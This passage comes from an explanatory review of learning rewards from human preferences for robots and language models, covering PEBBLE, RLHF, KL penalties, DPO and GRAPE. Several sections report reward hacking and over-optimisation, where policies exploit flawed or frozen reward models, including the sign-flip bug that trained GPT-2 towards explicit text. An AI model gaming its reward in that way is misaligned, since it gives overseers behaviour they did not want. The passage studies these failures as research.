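| Gentle and slow, or rough and fast | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Two nearly identical attempts | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Gentle and fast, or rough and slow | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 0 bits |

The 2017 objective rates a pair of nearly identical attempts as highly as a pair in which one attempt is gentler and the other faster, even though the person could only guess which of the nearly identical attempts is better. Information gain gives the nearly identical pair a score of zero.

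A neural reward model has too many weights for an exact version of this calculation, so researchers use approximations. Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested the disagreement measure from 2017 and a rule that picks pairs whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50. Both beat random choice on a four-legged walking task and generally helped on the harder simulated arm tasks, but made little difference on easier ones.

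A person's choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, so identifying the right one among a thousand equally likely reward functions takes about ten answers on average, even if every question is ideal. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* that a person has to study both trajectories carefully to answer each question.

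### PEBBLE: rescoring old attempts

PEBBLE uses SAC, an off-policy algorithm, so like HIL-SERL it can keep learning from old attempts. This is difficult because the reward model keeps changing. Suppose the arm grasps the cup by its rim early in training, and the reward model gives that step a reward of +0.3. After more comparisons, the model gives rim grasps −0.5, but the stored step still has its old reward. PEBBLE solves this by recalculating the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. The recorded images and movements are still accurate, so the robot doesn't have to repeat the attempts.

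PEBBLE also explores before anyone makes a comparison. An untrained policy moves almost randomly, which gives a person little to judge. For the first 10,000 steps, the robot therefore receives a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th most similar stored situation)

The arm gets a higher reward for reaching a new part of the table than for staying where it has often been, so the first clips that people see contain more varied behaviour.

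These were the numbers of comparisons PEBBLE used in 2021, all in simulation.

| Task | Who compared | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Three walking and running tasks | A program | 400 to 1,400 each |
| Six robot-arm tasks | A program | 2,500 to 50,000 each |
| Swinging a pole on a cart | The researchers | 50 |
| Backflip with a one-legged robot | The researchers | 50 |
| Waving a front leg | The researchers | 200 |
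| Walking naturally on two legs | The researchers | 200 |

After 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward at walking and running. An updated version of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 comparisons, did not match its own reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward. One benchmark's reward was flawed because a two-legged robot could get the maximum score while walking on only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, the robot learned to use both legs.

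The backflip needed 50 comparisons, against 900 in 2017, though researchers again made them instead of ordinary users.

### Five volunteers and a rough reward

Engineers usually know something about a task before they ask for comparisons. They know, for example, that an arm has to reach a window before it can open it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, turn such knowledge into a rough reward, called the prior, and use comparisons to learn a correction:

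reward = prior reward + learned correction

The prior reward can be a simple distance, code written by a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations, and it stays fixed. A network adds a correction between −1 and 1 to it at each step, and the sum goes into the Bradley-Terry formula.

An alternative is to train a reward network on demonstrations and then continue training it on comparisons. On a simulated button-pressing task, this stalled at 20% success, because the network almost stopped changing when the training objective switched. Using the same demonstration-based reward as a fixed prior raised success to 100%.

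Sometimes the correction has to undo part of the prior. For a simulated walking robot, GPT-5 wrote a reward that gave half the maximum score for standing still at the right height. The robot still learned to walk, but more slowly than with a simpler prior that rewarded only an upright torso.

Cao and colleagues tested the method with five volunteers, who taught a simulated arm to open a window. The volunteers watched pairs of animations side by side and pressed an arrow key to choose the better one. The budget was 400 comparisons, 20 every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000. Most of the project's simulated arm tasks used 5,000 comparisons answered by a program. The prior rewarded the arm only for bringing its hand closer to the object.

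Over five runs, the arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, though Cao and colleagues published this result only as learning curves. The interface displayed each clip's total true reward to help with close decisions, so volunteers could have followed the number instead of judging the movement. In one example, though, most preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. The experiment still doesn't show how well they would have taught the arm without the numbers.

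The project also tested its policies on a physical Franka arm. A program, rather than people, compared clips in simulation, and the researchers transferred the trained policies to the real arm. After 800,000 simulated steps, the project's method succeeded in 95% of attempts at a pick-and-reach task, while PEBBLE never succeeded. The gap was smaller for pushing a cube, where the project's method succeeded in 95% of attempts and PEBBLE in 90%.

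### Learning to peel with a knife

In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) used human judgments to improve a physical robot's peeling. A seven-jointed arm held a kitchen knife, with two cameras and a force sensor near the blade. The task suits human feedback because a peel can be too thick, too short or uneven without being a clear failure.

People first steered the robot through 50 peeling strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. A policy learned to imitate these strokes. One expert then labelled the recordings, choosing one of six thickness categories for every half second and a score from 0 to 9 for each whole stroke. Lin and colleagues call these judgments preferences, although the expert never compared two peels.

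The system converted both labels to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them. For apples, the formula was usually

reward = 0.85 × thickness score + 0.15 × overall score

A reward model learned to predict the expert's score from the camera images, force readings and action. On strokes it had not seen, it ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert. Christiano and colleagues had found that people are more consistent when comparing than when scoring, but this expert scored on a fixed scale with descriptions such as "short, thick" and "long, thin".

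To improve the policy, the researchers froze it and trained a small network to adjust its movements. They trained this network to imitate the recorded strokes again, but weighted each step in proportion to exp(β · reward). With β = 2, a step with a reward of 1 would count about four times as much as a step with a reward of 0.3. The robot needed no new practice, which avoids the burden of running reinforcement learning on a real arm. But the method depends on recordings that already contain good movements.

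| Training | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on thickness labels | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuning on overall scores | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

A peel counted as a success if it scored above 3. An overall score alone gives every step of a stroke the same value, so it doesn't show where the knife cut too deep. Thickness labels do show this, but they don't measure whether the whole peel is long and continuous.

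Each figure comes from only five trials. The gain in success is two extra apples and one extra potato, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. The near doubling of the average apple score is more convincing. The results also all depend on one expert's idea of a good peel, and Lin and colleagues leave disagreement between annotators to future work.

### When a program answers for the person

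In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues repeated the long-standing criticism that most research on preference learning in robotics replaces the person with a program that knows the true reward. Researchers do this because human answers are expensive. When people do take part, it is often in small demonstrations, such as teaching a simulated robot to lift a leg. PEBBLE and most of the work by Cao and colleagues fit this description.

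A program that always prefers the higher reward makes no mistakes, so Cao and colleagues reversed some of its answers at random to measure the effect of errors. MRN, an established preference method, succeeded in 16% of attempts at pressing a button when 10% of answers were wrong, and in 2% when 15% were wrong. Ibarz and colleagues estimated human error at up to 10%, so ordinary mistakes could be enough to make the method fail most of the time. Adding a hand-written prior raised success to 99% with 10% errors, but only to 46% with 15%.

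People's mistakes may do less damage than random ones because people err more often when two clips are nearly equal. Cao and colleagues also tried a program that chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities and so made most of its errors on close pairs. PEBBLE still succeeded 72% of the time, but this figure isn't directly comparable with MRN's because the methods differ.

Noise in people's choices can even be informative. If people choose one clip over another 55% of the time, the two are probably close in value; if they choose it 95% of the time, the difference is probably large. A program that never errs would choose the better clip every time in both cases. Zhu and colleagues cite this lack of noise as a possible obstacle to learning what people prefer.

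Programs can also break near-ties, ranking a total reward of 10.01 above one of 10.00, although a person would see no difference. Tien and colleagues describe a harder case, in which one robot moves quickly but close to fragile objects and another moves slowly but keeps its distance. A person may like something about each. If the interface forces a choice, the label looks the same as one from a clear preference. Cao and colleagues asked their volunteers to avoid ties, which Christiano and colleagues had allowed.

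These experiments also leave out fatigue. At three to five seconds per answer, PEBBLE's largest budget of 50,000 comparisons would take a person between 42 and 69 hours. When the researchers acted as trainers, their sessions lasted an hour at most, which is little evidence of how carefully someone would answer in the fortieth hour.

Unlike a program with a fixed reward, people may also change their criteria as the robot improves, much as the trainers of MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog did. Someone teaching a robot to set the table might prefer any successful grasp at first and later care only about gentle ones. PEBBLE keeps the early answers in its training data, so an outdated standard can still affect how it rescores old attempts.

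Researchers have mostly responded by making the simulated teachers less perfect. B-Pref, a benchmark from 2021, includes teachers that make mistakes, skip questions, report ties and give more weight to the end of a clip. Researchers can test one weakness at a time, but they still have to decide how often each one occurs. Only studies with people can show whether those settings are realistic.

### Reward models for many tasks

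A reward model trained on comparisons of table-setting is little use for folding shirts. General-purpose reward models instead take a video of any robot and a written instruction, and output a score. Developers built several in 2026 by training vision-language models on large collections of robot recordings.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights on about 45,000 scored examples. Most came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of successful demonstrations by many kinds of robots. Others came from RoboArena, where people had scored successful and failed attempts. To get more failures, the researchers paired successful videos with different instructions, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short, before the task was finished.

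The RoboReward models give each attempt a score from 1, for no success, to 5, for perfect completion. On 2,831 test examples that a person had checked, the larger model was off by an average of 0.67 points. GPT-5 mini, a general model from 2025, was almost as accurate at 0.69, while Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was off by 0.91. Accuracy also varied between robots, and the larger RoboReward model was off by 1.39 points on one two-armed robot.

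Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then used the scores to train a real robot arm. They compared the scores with success labels from a person, testing each policy 20 times.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion weights | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

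The automatic scores gave much of the benefit of human labels, but a person was still better at both tasks.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) brings comparisons back into the training. Its dataset contains more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robots and from videos of people, including many failures. For successful demonstrations, the model learns to predict progress, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. A failed attempt has no obvious progress score, because the robot may lift a cup and then drop it, so the model also learns to predict which of two videos better completes the instruction.

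The training program makes these comparisons without new annotators, by pairing successes with failures, the right task with a different one, and normal videos with partly reversed copies. Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings, measuring how well it ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts. On their scale, 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. A version that learned only progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.50, perhaps partly because a five-point scale produces many ties.

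The difference also appeared on a real arm, where reinforcement learning with Robometer's scores raised success on a single-stage task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer's developers ran this test, so independent results could be less favourable to their model.

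*TOPReward* (2026) skips robot-specific training altogether. It gives an existing vision-language model a video and the statement that the robot completes the task, then uses the model's probability for the word "True":

reward = log P("True" | video so far, instruction)

If the probability rises from 5% to 90% during an attempt, the reward rises from −3.0 to −0.1. This reward is easy to apply to a new task, but it scored only 0.13 in Liang and colleagues' ranking test.

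All three approaches reduce the work for each new task, but they still depend on human judgment. Demonstrators provided the examples of success, evaluators scored the RoboArena attempts, and a person checked RoboReward's test set. Robometer's developers looked at samples from each data source to find when the task was finished. Robometer's progress labels assume that a demonstrator advances steadily, so a pause during a recording still counts as progress.

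These models also mainly measure whether a robot completed the instruction, so they are a closer substitute for success labels than for personal preferences. Their scores don't reflect whether the owner of the table-setting arm prefers speed or gentleness. Liang and colleagues add that Robometer can't detect contact forces or an unstable grip until they have a visible effect.

A policy can also exploit the errors of a general-purpose model that stays fixed during training, as agents did with Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test for these problems. *FailBench* examines how reliably vision-language models judge robot success, and *CriticHack* evaluates visual rewards while a policy is optimising them.

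## Preference fine-tuning, from language models to robot policies

Christiano and colleagues' reward model had its greatest success outside robotics. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI adapted the method to text, using human comparisons to fine-tune language models. Roboticists have since applied the adapted method to vision-language-action models, which are built much like language models.

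### From video clips to text

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model trained on web pages to continue a given text. Workers from the labelling company Scale AI read a book excerpt and four possible continuations, and chose the happiest one or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive one. With about 5,000 choices per task, people preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. They preferred it to a model trained on an automatic sentiment score 77% of the time. Collecting 20,000 choices brought no clear gain.

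Fine-tuning worked less well for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text. Workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy. As with the gripper that only appeared to grasp, the reward model predicted people's choices, but those choices didn't match what the researchers wanted.

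For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) therefore worked much more closely with their labellers, whom they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies. They trained the labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgments. Labellers ended up agreeing with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The team collected 64,832 comparisons between two summaries of the same Reddit post, which took thousands of hours. People preferred the summaries of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, but those of the largest fine-tuned model were still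 preferred about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

The third project produced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives the reward model 36 pairs to learn from. The order of many pairs follows from the others, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, compared with at most one bit for a single comparison. The contractor also has to read the prompt only once to rank all nine answers.

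Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had provided no training data, preferred it about as often. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

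### A competent start, one score and a penalty

The 2017 agents started out moving almost at random, so they had to learn everything from comparisons. A language model can already write fluent text before anyone compares its answers, so the comparisons only have to select among things it already does sometimes. Success labels did much the same for the robot that had learned to fold shirts from demonstrations.

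The reward also became sparser. Christiano and colleagues' reward model scored every step, while these reward models give one score to a whole answer, which may contain hundreds of tokens. This brings back the credit assignment problem, but generating text takes so little compute that averaging over many answers can solve it. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million short texts.

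The third change was a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy π learns to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the policy's answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The logarithm compares how likely the two policies are to give the answer. If fine-tuning raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to 1%, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty for giving that answer is 0.23. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

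The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives a score at the end of the answer and a penalty at each token. The penalty is therefore the only dense part of the reward, and it measures how unusual the answer is rather than how good it is.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it stops the policy from giving the same answer every time. In the style tasks it also defined part of the goal, because the workers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent. Without it, a model rewarded for positive sentiment wrote strings of words such as "instantly easily easily easily!" InstructGPT's training added another term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary web text well, which reduced a loss of performance on some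 standard language tests.

### A reward with the wrong sign

During Ziegler and colleagues' project, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The total reward includes a penalty for departing from normal language, so this reversal would normally have rewarded the policy for departing from it and produced gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the penalty's two reversals cancelled out and only the human judgments stayed reversed.

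The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop the training, just as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

The accident shows that the penalty preserves only fluency. A reward model scores bad behaviour as well as good, so one wrong sign trains the policy towards whatever people like least. A table-setting arm with the same bug might still move smoothly while dropping the cups on the floor.

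### Over-optimisation

A reward with the right sign can also mislead the policy if training optimises it too strongly. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to judge the summaries. At first the summaries improved. With further optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising while people liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a form of reward hacking, which Ibarz and colleagues had seen in game-playing agents trained on frozen reward models.

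Measuring the effect precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised answers for the proxy score and tracked how the gold score changed.

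They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest true reward, 1, at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers and used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

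Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger policies peaked at almost the same distance as smaller ones. Surprisingly, the KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier, without raising the true reward at a given distance from the start. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

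How far a policy can safely go depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the true rewards of the possible answers follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve is only slightly higher than the best of a few. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise it and may exploit the proxy's errors.

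Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak reward grows with M, the number of comparisons. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of people. The peak closely followed the square root of log M, and a straight line in M fitted far worse. When M grows 500-fold, as it did here, the square root of log M grows by only 40%. The theory assumes that someone chooses all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover the approach of Christiano and colleagues, who kept asking about the policy's newest behaviour.

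### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single network can serve as both the policy and the reward model. The method, DPO, follows from the penalised objective in four steps.

1. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form. It multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and divides by a number Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

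   π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

2. Solving this equation for the reward gives

   r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

3. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels.

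4. What remains is a loss that contains only the two policies, with σ now standing for the logistic function:

   loss = −log σ(β · log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Suppose an arm starts out gripping a cup by the handle or the rim with equal probability, the handle is worth 1 and the rim 0, and β = 1. The first step gives a best policy that uses the handle 73% of the time. Working backwards, β times the logarithm of the probability ratio is 0.38 for the handle (0.73/0.5) and −0.62 for the rim (0.27/0.5). The difference is 1, the same as the difference between the rewards. The two policies are therefore enough to recover everything about the reward that affects a comparison. DPO needs no separate reward model because changing the policy's probabilities changes the reward they imply.

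DPO training raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly count for more. A pair gets a weight of 0.95 if the rejected answer's implied reward is 3 higher than the preferred answer's, and 0.05 if it is 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could cause a language model to degenerate. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. It also doesn't need the model to generate new answers during training, which would be a great advantage on a robot.

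DPO doesn't prevent over-optimisation, though. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. With weak penalties, the models were often at their best after a quarter of the data, then got worse. The share of pairs that a model ranked correctly barely predicted the quality of its summaries. Engineers therefore have to test the outputs, not just check the training statistics, to choose a stopping point. For a robot, that means running the policy repeatedly.

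### Contrastive Preference Learning: from one answer to many actions

DPO treats an answer as a single action and needs two answers to the same prompt. Two clips of a robot often start in different situations, and each contains dozens of actions with a new observation after every one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to such clips.

They started from the finding by Knox and colleagues that people seem to compare regret, which depends on the advantage of each action relative to the best policy. Hejna and colleagues then used a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied. In this version, the best policy π* and its advantage A* have a simple relation:

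A*(s, a) = α · log π*(a | s)

The constant α says how much variety is worth. Since the policy's own probabilities determine the advantage, the method can score a segment without learning a reward or an advantage separately:

score = Σ γᵗ · α · log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The Bradley-Terry formula turns two such scores into a predicted preference, and training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in the first clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in the second clip 0.2 and 0.3. With α and γ both equal to 1, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first clip is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.06) = 0.77. If the person chooses the second clip, training shifts probability towards the actions in that clip. DPO is the special case in which each clip has one action and both start from the same situation.

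With limited data, many policies fit the choices equally well, including some that tend to choose unrecorded actions. The method therefore gives the rejected clip a slightly lower weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

Hejna and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, training it on comparisons between segments of attempts by policies that succeeded about half the time. The main baseline learned a reward from comparisons and then a policy from that reward. When the trained policies received object positions as input and each segment appeared in only one comparison, the new method did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images, the two methods performed about equally, but the new one trained 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter of the weights.

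The method did best when the data included every possible pair of segments, or about 3.1 million pairs for 2,500 segments. A program made these comparisons. A person could produce the same ranking with perhaps 25,000 well-chosen comparisons, but at three to five seconds each, that would take 20 to 35 hours. On data with 100 or 500 real human choices about simulated walking and hopping, the method needed an additional network to guess the missing comparisons. Its results were mixed, with a clear win on one hopping dataset and a clear loss on one walking dataset. Later papers have built on the method. For example, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a variant that measures the policy's probabilities against a reference policy, as DPO does.

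### GRAPE: ranking a robot's whole attempts

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion weights. It treats a whole trajectory as the answer. The trajectory's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, and the DPO loss needs no other change. The two trajectories in a pair must start from the same situation, which serves as the prompt.

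Zhang and colleagues judged it too expensive to have people compare the robot's attempts, so they ranked them with a formula that combines whether the attempt succeeded, the probability the policy assigns to it, and a cost for each stage of the task. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and finds key points in the image, and a language model writes the cost functions, which measure quantities such as the distance between the gripper and an obstacle. The system pairs the best attempts with the worst, fine-tunes the policy on these pairs, collects new attempts and repeats.

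In real-robot tests covering 30 tasks, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time. OpenVLA succeeded 32.3% of the time after imitation alone and 39.3% after ordinary DPO with preferences about single steps. In simulation, pairing random successes with random failures gave an average success rate of 34.6%, and using the full ranking raised it to 43.1%, so the ranking contained useful information beyond the success labels.

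Changing the cost functions also changed how the real robot did its tasks:

| Training on the real robot | Attempts with a collision | Average steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53% | 142 | 35% |
| GRAPE, ranked mainly for safety | 30% | 146 | 54% |
| GRAPE, ranked mainly for efficiency | 58% | 126 | 52% |
| GRAPE, ranked mainly for completion | 39% | 132 | 58% |

The efficient version collided more often than the imitation policy, which shows that training on a ranking can worsen anything the ranking doesn't weight heavily enough. The safe version still hit something in three attempts out of ten.

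Like a success label, a trajectory-level preference doesn't show which actions caused the result. *STARE-VLA* (2025) addresses this by dividing attempts into stages and concentrating the update on the stages where the successful and failed attempts differ most. It applies this method to OpenVLA and to π0.5, a predecessor of π*0.6.

### Other results from 2025 and 2026

Several other projects have fine-tuned robot policies on preferences that a program generates. *NORA-1.5* (2025) ranks actions higher if they are close to an expert's, or if they should bring the robot closer to its goal according to a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. DPO on these preferences consistently beat imitation alone on two simulated benchmarks. Such results show that the training method works on robot policies, but not how well it would work with people's preferences.

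*Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) names two obstacles to moving these methods from text to robots. First, a robot's interactions are often irreversible. Once a cup has fallen, for example, the arm can't go back and try a second action from the same moment, so matched pairs are hard to collect. Second, the probabilities of action tokens don't correspond neatly to the quality of the movement. The paper's method gives training examples different weights to reduce both problems. The paper also discusses KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single examples marked as desirable or undesirable and so needs no pairs.

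Staying near the starting policy is a limitation when a person wants something the robot has hardly ever done. *PrefPI* (2026) uses preferences to steer a policy beyond its original behaviour. In one test, the robot barely threw an object under the starting policy, but after 14 rounds it threw much further. A strong penalty for departing from the starting policy would have discouraged this change.

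### Policies without convenient probabilities

DPO, GRAPE and Contrastive Preference Learning all use the probability that the policy assigns to an action. This is easy to compute for OpenVLA, which gives every action token a probability. But dividing movements into tokens makes them less precise, and many newer policies use flow matching instead.

*Self-Correcting VLA* (2026) describes flow matching, which mixes a recorded action x₁ with random noise x₀ in varying proportions. The network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from the mixture and the robot's observation by minimising the squared error. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until it reaches an action. The network never outputs the action's probability. Calculating it would require tracking how the flow stretches and squeezes the space around the action at every step,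 which is slow for a large model.

One substitute is to treat an action as probable when the network's squared error on it is small. The preference loss then improves whenever the error on the rejected action grows relative to the error on the preferred one. Suppose both errors start at 0.1, and training raises the error on the rejected action to 0.5 and the error on the preferred action to 0.2. The loss has improved, but the policy has become worse at producing the preferred action. DPO allows something similar in language models, where the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers often fall. In 2024 tests, Rafailov and colleagues found that a moderate fall accompanied better summaries and a larger fall accompanied worse ones.

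*FlowPRO* (2026) fine-tunes flow-matching policies on real robots and reports reward hacking when it applies DPO to them directly. Its own loss includes an explicit term that keeps the policy close to its previous version, and it learns from both preference pairs and demonstrations. RECAP's advantage conditioning avoids the problem because it doesn't use the probabilities that DPO relies on.

### Slow attempts and expensive resets

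Ziegler and colleagues' two million training texts were quick to generate because a computer can write thousands at once. If a robot needed 30 seconds for each attempt, two million attempts would take almost two years without a break. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem, since a robot can't set the table 150 times and keep only the best result. Methods like DPO help because they can learn from a fixed set of attempts, but old comparisons become less useful as the policy changes. GRAPE and *FlowPRO* therefore alternate between collecting attempts and training on them. Ziegler and colleagues also recommended working in batches for language models, after finding that continuous labelling made the software and label quality hard to manage.

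Getting nine answers to one prompt also only requires running the language model nine times. To get nine robot attempts from the same starting position, somebody has to put the plate, fork, knife and cup back each time. If their placement differs slightly, the person may prefer an attempt because it had an easier start.

Ranking robot attempts also takes up a person's time. Someone ranking nine written answers can skim them, but watching nine 30-second attempts at normal speed takes four and a half minutes. *SmoothVLA* (2026) lists the expense of good human preferences among the main obstacles to fine-tuning vision-language-action models. The expense matters less if each viewing yields more information than a choice or a ranking. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary. Two people may disagree about which problem is worst, but each is likely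 to accept that the other has named a real one.

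## Freeform Preference Learning: comparisons on criteria named in words

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, which a group at Stanford published in June 2026, gives an example of two robot attempts where neither is clearly better "overall". A robot arm has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast.

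If the annotators split evenly between the two attempts, the reward model learns to give both attempts the same score. It learns nothing from this pair about hygiene or dropping, although every annotator may have noticed both problems.

In Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), the Stanford researchers' method, people name their own criteria, such as speed or hygiene, and compare the attempts separately on each one. Earlier projects had found ways to turn people's words into rewards.

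### Rewards from remarks

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied how people teach when they can use any words they like. They had 104 pairs of people play an online game. In each pair, a learner steered a robot around the screen to collect coloured shapes without knowing what each was worth. A teacher, who could see the values, sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. The messages took three forms.

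| Form | Example | What the sentiment applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Keep it up excellent" | Everything the learner collected in that round |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in that corner |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Yellow objects |

Evaluative remarks appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved.

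To learn from these messages, a program estimates how positive or negative each remark is and which features it refers to. It then looks for the rewards that best explain the sentiment, using linear regression:

sentiment ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

Here w₁ is the reward the teacher attaches to feature 1, and f₁ is that feature's share of the remark. Suppose the table-setting arm puts a cup down gently but slowly, and the teacher says "Good job", which the program scores at +4. The two features share the praise equally, so ½w(gentle) + ½w(slow) = 4, and many pairs of values satisfy this equation. If the teacher adds "Slow is bad", scored at −2, then w(slow) is −2 and w(gentle) must be 10. The actual method also allows for noise and starts from a prior belief about the rewards.

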